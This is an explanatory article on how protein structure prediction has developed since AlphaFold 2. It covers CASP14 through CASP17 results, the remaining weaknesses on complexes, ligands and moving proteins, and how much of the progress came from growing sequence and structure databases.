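Only 5 of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70, according to *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*. Three were chains from complexes, and two were proteins measured by NMR. The paper gives two possible explanations for the NMR cases: the NMR structures may be less accurate than the predictions, or AlphaFold 2 may do worse on proteins in solution because it learned from crystal structures.

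Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* by comparing the predictions with the laboratories' raw data as well as with the finished structures. The main NMR measurement produces a peak when two hydrogen atoms are within about 5 ångströms of each other. A good structure should therefore explain the observed peaks and contain few close pairs without a peak. The team combined these two requirements into a score that is 0 for a random chain and 1 for the best fit the data allow.

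The three NMR targets gave three different results:

- **T1055**, part of a vaccinia virus protein. The best AlphaFold 2 model fitted the data better than any of the laboratory's own models, 0.63 against 0.58. The laboratory's structure explained slightly more of the peaks, but AlphaFold 2's models had fewer close pairs without a peak, probably because their side chains were better packed.
- **T1027**, a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal. The laboratory's models scored 0.64 to 0.68 and the best AlphaFold 2 model 0.58. In the laboratory's structure, a helix from the start of the chain fills a pocket in the core. AlphaFold 2 put a helix from the other end there. A few peaks fit only the AlphaFold 2 version, so a small share of the molecules may have that shape.
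- **T1029**, a bacterial protein. AlphaFold 2's best model scored only 47 against the original structure. When researchers reanalysed the data with the model as a guide, the score against the new structure was 89. That agreement isn't independent evidence, because the model shaped the new structure. But *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that the revised structure also did better on other NMR quality measures.

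Neither general explanation fits all three. The experiment was probably at fault for T1029, and the prediction mostly at fault for T1027.

The lowest-scoring cryo-EM target was a subunit of the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with. The organisers describe the assembly as having 52 parts, though Jumper and colleagues give 78. Part of each subunit takes the place of part of its neighbour, so the subunit's shape depends on the others. AlphaFold 2 predicted a long sheet in the subunit but at the wrong angle, and scored about 50. The organisers do not regard the result as a computational failure in that respect, because CASP had not told participants how the parts fit together.

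LmrP, the transporter, has at least two correct shapes, one open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside. AlphaFold 2's first five predictions were nearly identical, so the team used different sets of templates to obtain the other shape. In the measured structure, a large molecule in the pore held the protein open to the outside, and the third submitted model matched that structure best. A later comparison of the models with distances measured in LmrP suggests that the first model was a correct prediction of the shape open to the inside, which no laboratory had yet solved.

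### Solving crystal structures with predictions

A crystallographer's detector records how strong each scattered X-ray beam is, but not its phase, the point its wave has reached in its cycle. The crystallographer needs both to calculate where the atoms are. In molecular replacement, the crystallographer fits a model of a similar structure into the crystal, calculates phases from it, and combines them with the measured strengths. If the model is too inaccurate, the phases are too poor to determine the structure.

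In August 2020, the CASP assessors were discussing the extraordinary results of group 427, whose identity they didn't know. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues then offered as a target, T1100, a membrane receptor whose structure they had been unable to solve from their X-ray data for almost a decade. Because nobody had determined the structure, no group could have obtained it in advance.

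Group 427 was AlphaFold 2, and its models solved the structure readily. They scored around 80 when compared with the solved structure. The next best groups scored around 55. Their models had the overall fold right but too many local errors to work well in molecular replacement.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that researchers used CASP14 models to solve three difficult crystal structures and one structure from a cryo-EM map. Alexander and colleagues count five targets solved with CASP models. In a later test of other targets, only two lacked a model good enough for molecular replacement. A model also revealed a mistake in one laboratory's structure, where the sequence was misaligned with the backbone. The model correctly showed which of two prolines had a rare bond arrangement, found in only about one proline in 15.

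The organisers concluded that CASP14 had produced "a solution to the classical protein folding problem", but limited the claim to single proteins. They reported only small progress since CASP13 for complexes of several proteins.

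## Is the problem solved, and what have the rounds since 2020 shown?

For most single proteins, programs now predict the shape about as accurately as laboratories can measure it. They are less reliable for complexes, in which several chains bind together, and do poorly on proteins that switch between shapes. CASP15 brought a large gain on complexes in 2022, but CASP16 added little in 2024. The organisers of CASP16, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, wrote that "things seem to have stalled".

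### What people mean by "solved"

Calling the problem solved may mean that programs can predict the shape of a single protein, that they can also predict how proteins bind and move, or that scientists understand how a chain folds. CASP's results support the claim about single proteins, partly support the claim about binding, and have almost no bearing on whether scientists understand folding.

After CASP14, the organisers called the folding problem solved for single proteins, meaning that the final shape could be predicted. Outeiral (2026), in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, objects to this use of the word "folding". He is a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper and built a small test set from the few proteins whose folding pathways researchers have measured. He argues that the order in which the parts of a chain come together leaves no trace in related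 sequences, so no amount of sequence data will reveal it.

There is some evidence that AlphaFold 2 has learned physics as well as patterns. Outeiral cites work by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov showing that the network can identify, to some extent, which structures have low energy. But a program can rank finished structures by energy without being able to predict how a real chain folds into them.

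### Single proteins

Assessors at CASP16 in 2024 scored 54 evaluation units from single proteins, 42 of them whole chains. The median score of the best models was above 90, as it had been at CASP14 in 2020. The median rose slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024.

In 21 of the 54 units (about 39 per cent), no model reached 90. The share in CASP14 was roughly a third, but whole chains are harder to score well on than separate domains. Size seems to be the main cause, because only three of the 21 came from targets with fewer than 500 residues. One of those three had an NMR structure, and predictions almost always agree less well with NMR structures, for reasons that Kryshtafovych and colleagues don't fully understand.

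Membrane and viral proteins, which people expected to be hard to predict, mostly were not. Over three rounds, models of membrane proteins were as accurate as models of other proteins, though there were only 15 membrane protein units. Models of viral proteins scored only slightly worse on average, but they received some of the lowest scores. CASP16 had too few targets with small alignments to show how well programs predict proteins with hardly any known relatives.

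The best individual entry by GDT_TS was Yang-Server, an automatic program whose developers worked mostly on building good sequence alignments for AlphaFold. It beat AlphaFold 3 mainly by producing fewer poor models. The field as a whole also made fewer bad predictions, while its good ones stayed about the same. A ceiling set by experimental error would produce this pattern, but if methods had stalled generally, bad predictions would probably have stayed as common as before. "Solved" is a fair description for a protein of moderate size with known relatives and one stable shape.

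### CASP15 and the gain on complexes

DeepMind did not enter CASP15, but most of the leading groups built on AlphaFold 2, whose code DeepMind had released in 2021. Within days of that release, according to Outeiral, users found that the program could predict the structure of a pair of proteins if they entered both sequences as one chain, with a large gap or a flexible linker between them. This worked because residues also co-evolve across the interface where two proteins meet. DeepMind then released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version designed for protein complexes.

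CASP scores an interface by comparing the contacts between chains in the model with those in the measured structure. The score, ICS, combines precision P with recall R, the share of real contacts that the model contains:

ICS = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the measured interface has 50 contacts and the model has 40, of which 36 are correct. Then precision (P) is 0.90, recall (R) is 0.72 and the ICS is 0.80. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the increase between CASP14 and CASP15 as huge and attribute it directly to AlphaFold methods.

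Some complexes remained difficult, especially those in which an antibody binds its target, the antigen. The immune system makes antibodies by shuffling and mutating genes within one animal's lifetime, so the two sides of the interface have no shared evolutionary history to learn from. Björn Wallner's group did best on these targets in CASP15 by running AlphaFold many times, which gave it more chances to find the right interface. To get different structures from these runs, the group varied the random starting values and the alignment, fed the output back through the network more times, and switched off random parts of the network (dropout).

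CASP15 also piloted tests on RNA, on small molecules bound to proteins, and on proteins with several shapes. In one case, a single mutation made a protein exchange a domain with its neighbour. Several groups correctly predicted this arrangement, although nobody had seen it before.

### What AlphaFold 3 added

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, just as CASP16 was starting. The model accepts DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. A simpler network, the Pairformer, replaces the Evoformer. A diffusion model replaces the structure module, starting with atoms in random positions and moving them in steps towards a plausible structure. Outeiral considers the approach unchanged despite the new architecture, because AlphaFold 3 still gets much of its information from co-evolution.

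For proteins alone, CASP16 showed only a modest improvement over AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 had the same median GDT_TS on single proteins, but AlphaFold 3 had the higher average. On seven units, AlphaFold 3 scored over 10 points more than ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold 2. Three of these units were viral proteins, perhaps because AlphaFold 3 depends less on a good sequence alignment. On complexes, AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2, and the best group was slightly better than AlphaFold 3.

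AlphaFold 3 had a clearer advantage on ligands, the small molecules that bind to proteins. Two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia, gave CASP16 the structures of 228 complexes between proteins and candidate drugs. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control, and it beat every participating group, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Modellers usually count an error below 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want 1 ångström. About half the AlphaFold 3 models were that accurate. A set of very poor models raised its average error to nearly 2 ångströms. For almost every target, at least one group submitted an accurate model.

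These were fairly easy targets. The PDB already contained structures of the proteins, some of them with similar molecules bound, and 189 of the 228 complexes involved a single enzyme, autotaxin. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which accuracy fell sharply for new kinds of complex.

Outeiral describes a test that suggests why. Researchers took CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the molecule ATP, and changed every residue in the binding pocket to glycine, which has no side chain to hold the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put the ATP where it had been. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanine residues instead, the programs kept the ATP there even though its atoms overlapped with the protein's. The programs' predictions seem to be based on memorized positions of ATP in proteins like CDK2, not on whether it would fit.

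Drug designers also need to know how tightly each compound binds, and predictions of this were poor. Their rank correlation with the measured values (Kendall's τ) was only 0.42. If no two compounds tied, about 71 per cent of pairs were in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Giving participants the measured structures didn't improve their predictions, so inaccurate structures were not the main obstacle.

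### Complexes in CASP16

*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* has the subtitle "Are We Making Progress?", and the scores suggest some progress. On 40 complexes, the median ICS was about 0.8, somewhat higher than in CASP15, and there were fewer very poor results. But Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the assessors thought slightly easier targets might account for some of the gain. The organisers believe models can still improve before they match the accuracy of experiments, although they have no measured upper limit for complexes.

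*Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* calls complexes "an unsolved challenge". In CASP16, half the targets got only partially good predictions, and over 30 per cent were very difficult. Predictions were worst for very large assemblies and for interfaces where the program had neither a template nor co-evolution to guide it. A biologist studying a common type of complex can expect better results. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a collaboration including DeepMind has added almost two million high-confidence predicted complexes to a public database, though the confidence is the program's own estimate.

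On immune complexes, the most successful group in CASP16 was kozakovvajda, which combined AlphaFold with an older method called docking. A docking program takes the shapes of two molecules, tries many ways of fitting them together, and scores each fit with a physical formula. The group used the results as starting points for generating many predictions with several versions of AlphaFold. Its successes included a small llama antibody bound to human haemoglobin. Scores were still poor for three of the eight immune targets, and it isn't clear how much docking contributed. Laboratories that supplied targets also saw progress. In *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, they list three antibody complexes as accurately predicted and two as still difficult.

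CASP16 made the task more realistic by initially withholding the number of copies of each chain in a complex, which researchers often don't know. Earlier rounds had provided this number, which made complexes look easier to predict than they are. Many groups worked out the right number for about 70 per cent of the targets, usually by looking at related complexes in the PDB.

Another problem with heavy sampling is picking the best of thousands of models. A team called MassiveFold gave participants about 8,040 models for each of many targets. These mostly didn't improve on the best results, though they helped some of the weaker groups.

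On 24 single-protein targets where the models varied widely in quality, the model with the highest confidence score from AlphaFold 2 typically had an lDDT only 0.02 below that of the best available model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best independent methods chose models about 0.05 below the best. For complexes, a simple consensus method typically chose a model about 0.1 below the best on a similar scale, and sometimes much further below. This method needs hundreds of models to work, so it has little practical use. The best individual method did slightly worse. For most complexes, at least one group picked a nearly optimal model, but no group did so consistently.

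### Proteins with more than one shape

Many proteins have several working shapes, and CASP calls the full set an ensemble.

CASP16 had ten targets with distinct alternative shapes. The assessors counted five partial successes, but only one group of accurate models showed a previously unknown state. The protein was a porin, a barrel-shaped channel in which some strands bend inwards when a ligand binds. But the PDB already contained distant relatives in a similar state, so the programs may have mostly copied known structures.

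In another test, groups predicted the range of positions that two domains take when a flexible six-residue linker joins them. They could submit up to 1,000 structures, each with an estimate of how common it is. The assessors compared these with measurements from NMR and from X-ray scattering in solution. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that fitted the X-ray data best did not rank highly on the NMR data.

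Wrong predictions are also hard to identify in this category. If a program predicts a shape that no laboratory has seen, the shape may be wrong or the experiment may have missed it. A blind test needs reliable reference data, and there is very little for moving proteins. Outeiral thinks there has been no real progress on ensembles and puts much of the blame on this shortage.

### CASP17

The organisers designed CASP17, in 2026, around these weaknesses. Immune complexes became a separate category, which now includes T-cell receptors, the proteins that immune cells use to recognise infected cells. Other categories covered ligands, nucleic acids, ensembles and "difficult" proteins (membrane proteins, proteins of more than 1,000 residues, and proteins with few relatives). The organisers also stopped collecting accuracy estimates for single-protein models from independent programs, because the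 developers' own estimates had become reliable.

In its call for targets, CASP told laboratories that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it. This directs effort towards unsolved problems, but it makes CASP17 scores hard to compare with earlier ones, because average scores could fall even if every method had improved.

The rule also makes AlphaFold less useful as a fixed baseline. Suppose two equally good programs, A and B, each fail on 20 proteins out of 100, independently. If the organisers choose the 20 on which A fails, A fails on all of them while B fails on only about four, so B looks far better. Most entrants build on AlphaFold and share many of its failures, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it would still make AlphaFold 3 look worse than its rivals.

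The conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had taken several first places. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) lists first places for single proteins, immune complexes, complexes overall, chain counts and some kinds of accuracy estimation. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models, much as the meta-servers of the early 2000s did.

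Mao and Yang's source is the supercomputing centre itself, and they give ranks but no accuracy scores. Ranks alone don't show progress, because every round has a winner, including the rounds during the long plateau. Judging whether CASP17 ended the stall on immune complexes would require the scores and some allowance for how much harder the targets were.

### Has little followed AlphaFold 2?

Outeiral argues that progress has slowed because programs already extract nearly all the information that co-evolution provides. He points out that AlphaFold 3 and its successors had far more funding than AlphaFold 2 but produced only marginal gains. He doubts that computing power is the limit, because he estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 at 2026 prices. He accepts that a shortage of structures matters but doesn't think it is the root cause.

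In his account, prediction accuracy rises with the strength of the evolutionary signal. The signal is strongest within a single protein, almost as strong between proteins that have long bound each other, much weaker between proteins and DNA, and absent between proteins and drugs. The CASP16 results broadly fit this order, with single proteins ahead of complexes and antibodies near the bottom. The ligand results fit it less well, since AlphaFold 3 did fairly well without any such signal, though it could draw on similar complexes in the PDB.

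Designed proteins are harder for him to explain, because AlphaFold predicts them well even though they have no evolutionary history. His explanation is that AlphaFold uses co-evolution to narrow the search, and then uses something like a learned energy function to recognise a good structure. Designers favour tidy, stable folds, for which the search is easy, so AlphaFold can predict them without the evolutionary signal.

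Some newer results suggest that more can be done. Outeiral himself notes that IsoDDE, a 2026 system from Isomorphic Labs, reportedly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. *Biohub releases a world model of protein biology* reports that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 on antibody complexes, even without an alignment. Data may also matter more than Outeiral allows. Inc. Russia reports that drug companies trained an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3 on 20,167 of their private structures. On 1,056 test complexes, the share of the model's predictions that were highly accurate rose from about a third to more than half. But the companies' study has not been peer-reviewed, and the other two claims come from the systems' developers.

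Outeiral's complaint is strongest for antibodies, new ligands and moving proteins. For single proteins, AlphaFold 2 left little room for improvement. Predictions of complexes improved greatly in 2022, though most of that gain also came from AlphaFold 2. The stall he describes covers only one interval between CASP rounds, from 2022 to 2024, whereas the plateau before co-evolution methods lasted most of a decade.

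### Can general-purpose models predict structures?

General-purpose AI models, trained mainly on text and code, have recently begun trying to predict protein structures without specialised programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's models match or beat specialised programs on many protein-design tasks, but calls predicting a complete structure a clear weakness.

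HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports average TM-scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for an unreleased internal model, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2. The models are improving quickly, but even 0.38 is below the 0.5 that usually indicates the right fold. They may do better at design because a designer can choose a shape that is easy to get right, while a predictor has to work with whatever evolution produced, which is how Outeiral explains AlphaFold's success at design.

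*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on CASP16 targets. Coding agents are general-purpose models that can write and run programs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on targets with close templates, but they averaged less than half its score when a search found no template.

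According to the paper's abstract, people have "totally underestimated" coding agents. The scores support the narrower claim that agents can find a template and build on it, as modellers did in the 1990s. The test also isn't blind in CASP's sense, because laboratories have been publishing the CASP16 structures since 2024 and some may be in the agents' training data. The agents had the old difficulty of choosing between predicted structures. When they used energy scores from Rosetta and similar programs to pick the better of two attempts, they did barely better than chance.

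## How much of the gain came from growing databases?

Growing databases explain part of the rise in CASP scores in the 1990s and perhaps much of the improvement in contact prediction around 2016, but little of the jump in 2020. Prediction programs use measured structures as templates and training examples, and they use alignments of known sequences to find which residues vary together. Both collections grew throughout CASP's history, so a higher score in a later round could come from better methods, better data or both.

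### How fast the databases grew

RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* gives the number of structures in the archive at the end of each year:

| Year | Structures | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2,871 | |
| 2004 | 28,680 | 10-fold |
| 2014 | 105,052 | 3.7-fold |
| 2020 | 172,815 | 1.6-fold |
| 2025 | 245,392 | 1.4-fold |

The total number of structures passed 250,000 in early 2026. Laboratories released about 11,000 structures a year from 2016 to 2019, and that rate hardly rose. AlQuraishi pointed this out after CASP13 and concluded that "waiting things out will not help", in a passage that Outeiral quotes.

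The totals also overstate the variety of proteins, because laboratories often measure the same protein many times, for example with different drugs bound to it. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) reports about 640,000 protein chains in the archive, of which only about 132,000 were unique.

Sequence databases grew much faster, because DNA sequencing became cheap. Much of the later growth came from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without growing the organisms. The BFD, the database built for AlphaFold 2, started from about 2.4 billion sequences in general, soil and marine collections. For *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust*, Buchfink, Barbé and colleagues (2026) gathered 22.8 billion in the spring of 2022, or 19.4 billion without duplicates. Grouping these by the BFD's rules gave 335 million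 groups with at least three members, 5.5 times as many as the BFD has. Another 1.16 billion sequences matched no other sequence closely enough to join a group, so they probably add little to alignments.

### What structures cost, and what the Protein Structure Initiative added

Solving a single structure takes "months to years of painstaking effort", according to Jumper and colleagues. Outeiral writes that it often took years and millions of dollars. Outeiral's description probably applies to difficult cases, since the 15,730 structures released in 2025 would have cost almost $16 billion at even a million dollars each.

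In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health began funding the Protein Structure Initiative, which ran until 2015 and tried to make determining protein structures faster and more systematic. It was part of structural genomics, a movement that, as *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* explains, aimed to obtain a structure for every protein that a genome encodes. Laboratories would measure some of the structures at high speed, and computers would model the rest using those as templates.

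*Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* reports that nine centres produced over 1,100 structures in the Initiative's first five years, or about 24 per centre per year. More than 700 of these were "unique", meaning that less than 30 per cent of the sequence matched any protein of known structure. By the end of the second phase, in 2010, the total was over 4,800, of which 85 per cent were unique. All these structures together made up only about 7 per cent of the archive, but a unique structure is more useful to modellers than another version of a known one, because it can be the first template for a whole protein family. The third phase concentrated on biological questions, including complexes and membrane proteins.

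The Initiative also changed where CASP got its targets. Structural genomics projects provided more than half of the targets in CASP6 and the vast majority in CASP7. For CASP7, the largest contributors deposited finished structures in the PDB, which held them back for three weeks while groups made predictions. Moult and colleagues report that with this arrangement CASP no longer lost targets because their structures were not ready in time, and that it nearly ended leaks, which had been a particular problem in CASP6.

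The Initiative therefore affected the scores in both directions. Its structures gave later rounds more templates, which made targets easier. But laboratories had chosen many of the Initiative's proteins because the archive held nothing similar, so these were probably harder targets than average. After the Initiative ended, CASP again relied on many separate laboratories. According to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, 48 groups in 14 countries supplied the 93 targets that assessors used in 2022, and the organisers cancelled five others because no structure arrived in time.

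### Why better data can look like a better method

Suppose a program only copies the best template. In one round, the template matches 60 per cent of the target exactly and has nothing for the rest, so the model gets a GDT_TS of about 60. Ten years later, a laboratory has measured the structure of a closer relative that matches 90 per cent of a similar target, so the same program, with no changes to its code, scores about 90.

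*Automatic Prediction of Protein 3D Structures by Probabilistic Multi-template Homology Modeling* counts 121 template-based and 26 free-modelling targets in CASP9, and 111 template-based and 15 free-modelling targets in CASP10. It attributes the high share of template-based targets to the growth of the databases.

CASP's difficulty scale corrects for most of this effect, because a target with a closer template counts as easier. A program that only copies templates should therefore stay on the same trend line. The scale does not correct for the size of alignments, so two targets with equally good templates get the same difficulty even if one has 20 known relatives and the other has 2,000. It also doesn't account for how many structures a neural network could learn from.

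The ColabFold baseline searched each round's current databases, so new sequences could raise its score as well as the leading groups' scores. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* treats the rise in ColabFold's score between CASP15 and CASP16 as a sign of easier targets, but newer databases may account for some of it.

### Old programs with new data

The cleanest way to measure the effect of data is to run the same program with old and new databases. Rost (2001), in *Protein Secondary Structure Prediction Continues to Rise*, credited recent gains in secondary structure prediction to both larger databases and better searches. Przybylski and Rost (2002), in *Alignments grow, secondary structure prediction improves*, then separated the two effects using PHD, a pair of eight-year-old programs that label each residue as part of a helix, part of a strand or neither. PHD labelled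 about 72 per cent of residues correctly with simple alignments, and 75 per cent with larger databases and repeated PSI-BLAST searches.

More than 60 per cent of this improvement, or roughly 1.8 percentage points, came from the growth of the databases. Changes to details of the alignment procedure, such as the gap penalty, and the repeated searches each contributed about 20 per cent, or roughly 0.6 points. Przybylski and Rost also found that adding relatives eventually stops helping, although most protein families had not yet reached that point.

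The result shows that data alone can improve an old program, but the task was much easier than predicting a whole structure. A helix depends mostly on nearby residues, so a program can label it without predicting how distant parts of the chain fit together.

In another rerun, more data mainly increased the number of proteins a program could handle. *Protein interface classification by evolutionary analysis* describes a program that predicts whether two proteins touching in a crystal also bind each other in the cell. It needs at least ten sufficiently different relatives of a protein to make a prediction. The team ran it with archived releases of UniProt, a large public sequence database. The program could make predictions for 27 per cent of the test cases with the 2003 release and 65 per cent with the 2012 release.

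For contact prediction, the best evidence comes from the developers of MetaPSICOV, the leading program of CASP11, whose successor did much better in CASP12. *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12* attributes at most about 5 percentage points of the gain to the developers' changes, and about 13 points to the choice of targets and the number of sequences available. At least six free-modelling targets in CASP12 had more than 500 effective sequences, compared with one in CASP11. Without those six, the new program's precision was only 35 per cent.

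A few very deep alignments raised the average score in CASP12, but the median doesn't show this because the median number of effective sequences was almost the same in both rounds (44 in CASP11 and 42 in CASP12). The developers think that all groups' gains between these rounds were inflated in this way. But they don't separate the effect of which targets happened to be chosen from the effect of larger databases, and their estimate of 5 points is for their own program. Xu's deep network, which came first in CASP12, had also beaten the original MetaPSICOV on the same proteins in retrospective tests, so part of the field's gain came from better methods.

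### The jump of 2020

AlphaFold 2 had few new measured structures to learn from. DeepMind trained it on structures released by 30 April 2018, about when CASP13 began, so the groups in that earlier round already had access to nearly all of them. AlphaFold 2 could use newer structures as templates, but templates made little difference except when the alignment contained few related sequences.

Most of the sequences AlphaFold 2 used were not new. The BFD's sources that have dates are from 2017, and the version of MGnify, another collection of environmental sequences, was from December 2018. Only one of AlphaFold 2's four main sequence databases, UniRef90, was a 2020 release. The Scientist reports that Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, suggested building the alignments from environmental sequences. This improved how DeepMind used existing data.

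The choice of databases mattered. AlphaFold 2 loses 6.1 points without the BFD and MGnify, but that loss would still leave its average GDT_TS in CASP14 at about 82.

Comparing groups within one round also holds the public data constant. In CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was about a third of the next group's on the same proteins. The BFD was public and several other CASP teams used it, so it did not give DeepMind an exclusive advantage.

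These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because groups search different databases. *Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction*, written after CASP13, reports that some rival groups found more related sequences for certain targets by searching environmental sequences that the paper's own program had left out. The search method matters too. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* describes a system that found an average of 2,279 sequences per protein, compared with 2,724 for AlphaFold 2, but its sequences were more varied. The system was more accurate than AlphaFold 2 even without its private environmental databases, and adding them made it significantly more accurate still.

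Structures released after 2018 have not obviously improved predictions. *OpenProteinSet* describes a copy of AlphaFold 2 that researchers trained on the archive as it stood in December 2021, when it held about a third more structures than in 2018. On 90 domains from CASP15, the copy had an average GDT_TS of 73.8, compared with 74.6 for the original. Both averages are uncertain by about 5 points, so the comparison could miss a small benefit. The copy was also trained partly on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, which would tend to make their predictions similar.

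### Training AlphaFold 2 on a fraction of the archive

Ahdritz and colleagues ran the most direct test of how many structures the new method needs. DeepMind had published the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it, so Ahdritz's team wrote its own version, OpenFold, trained it from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. The network reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time, which made it practical to repeat the early part of training many times on smaller sets of structures.

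The team trained networks on random samples of 1,000 to 17,000 chains. It did not use self-distillation, because predictions from a fully trained network would have passed on information from the structures left out of the samples. It also trained networks on only some of the topologies, or fold types, in a standard classification of protein domains. The table gives the average lDDT, here on a scale from 0 to 1, on a test set of nearly 200 newer structures.

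| Training set | Number of chains | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | just over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10% of fold types | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of fold types | about 2,000 | 0.57 |

The network did almost as well when trained on less than 8 per cent of the chains as when trained on all of them. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 1,000 random chains gave a better result than 2,000 from a narrow range of folds. Even so, networks could predict shapes they had hardly seen. Two networks, one trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices and the other almost entirely on proteins made of sheets, each scored above 0.7 on domains containing both. Ahdritz and colleagues infer that the network learns mainly from local patterns, which recur in many folds.

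They also point out that the network trained on 1,000 chains did better than AlphaFold 1, which was trained on more than 100,000 chains and had a median lDDT of 0.62 in CASP13. They conclude that AlphaFold 2's design is 100 times more data-efficient. The comparison is too loose to support that number, because the two scores come from different proteins and CASP targets tend to be harder than a typical new structure. But the small gap in accuracy between training on 10,000 chains and training on the full set still shows that the design had a large effect.

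The experiment doesn't show that anyone could have built AlphaFold 2 from 10,000 structures. DeepMind developed the design with the full archive to train and test on, and OpenFold kept DeepMind's settings. A team with only 10,000 structures would have had to find out which kinds of attention, error measures and training schedules work, with far fewer proteins to check them on.

The OpenFold experiment also doesn't show that AlphaFold 2 was possible in 1999, when the archive first held more than 10,000 structures. Many of those were near-copies, so they covered a much narrower range of proteins than a random sample of today's unique chains. Even the OpenFold networks trained on small samples had full modern alignments, which contain a good deal of structural information. The early co-evolution programs found contacts in alignments without learning from any measured structures.

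All the networks in the table were trained for much less time than a full run. A fully trained OpenFold reaches about 0.90. Ahdritz and colleagues note that networks trained so briefly don't learn the rarer kinds of local structure, or how to estimate a structure's energy roughly, as the fully trained network can. With more training, a network given 10,000 chains might reach 0.90, or it might start to memorise its examples.

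### Proteins with few known relatives

AlphaFold 2 needs far fewer related sequences than earlier programs did, but it still needs some. *Deep learning extends de novo protein modelling coverage of genomes* reports how often DMPfold, a program from 2019, predicted the right fold:

| Sequences in the alignment | Correct fold |
|---|---|
| 50–100 | 22% |
| 100–200 | 38% |
| 200–500 | 57% |
| 500–1,000 | 58% |
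| 1,000–10,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 or more | 84% |

DMPfold was an advance on programs such as PSICOV, which needed large alignments to work at all. DMPfold's accuracy was still rising at 10,000 sequences, whereas AlphaFold 2 gains little beyond about 100. The two counts are not quite comparable, because similar sequences count for less in the AlphaFold 2 figure, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

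AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply only when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Jumper and colleagues think this is because the network uses the alignment to find the protein's rough shape early on, and can then refine that shape without relying much on the alignment. The few CASP14 proteins whose scores changed greatly when the team removed databases probably fell below 30 sequences or so.

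The dependence on alignment depth was still visible in CASP15. *Improving AlphaFold2-based protein tertiary structure prediction with MULTICOM in CASP15* compares AlphaFold 2's GDT_TS with the logarithm of the effective number of sequences in the alignment. For 39 domains from proteins that were not part of a complex, the correlation was 0.84, so alignment depth statistically accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in accuracy. For domains from complexes, the correlation was practically zero, probably because neighbouring chains help determine their shape.

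Part of the correlation may instead reflect the better X-ray data that Kryshtafovych and colleagues found for well-studied protein families.

Buchfink and colleagues tested whether more sequences improve predictions for proteins that have few. They sampled 10,000 groups from their new collection and found 473 proteins for which AlphaFold 2's usual databases gave fewer than 30 sequences. They then ran AlphaFold 2 with the new collection in place of the BFD and MGnify. Its confidence score, pLDDT, rose for 366 proteins and fell for 107. They report an average rise of 7.7 points, but their averages before and after, 52.9 and 62.6, differ by 9.7.

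The researchers had picked proteins likely to benefit, and an average of 62.6 is still low. They measured only the program's confidence, because there were no experimental structures to check the predictions against.

### Why data was necessary but not sufficient

The co-evolution methods could not have worked without large sequence databases. Researchers had the basic idea decades before they had enough sequences to use it. According to *Effect of the sequence data deluge on the performance of methods*, more data and better methods together turned contact prediction from barely better than chance into a practical tool. Neural networks also needed measured structures to learn from, though probably many fewer than the archive held by 2018.

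The Protein Data Bank more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2012, from 19,387 structures to 86,162, and sequence databases also grew quickly. Yet backbone accuracy hardly changed over the same period, from CASP5 to CASP10, when modellers still lacked methods that could make full use of the extra templates and sequences. Accuracy rose most between the end of 2018 and the end of 2020, when the archive grew by only 17 per cent.

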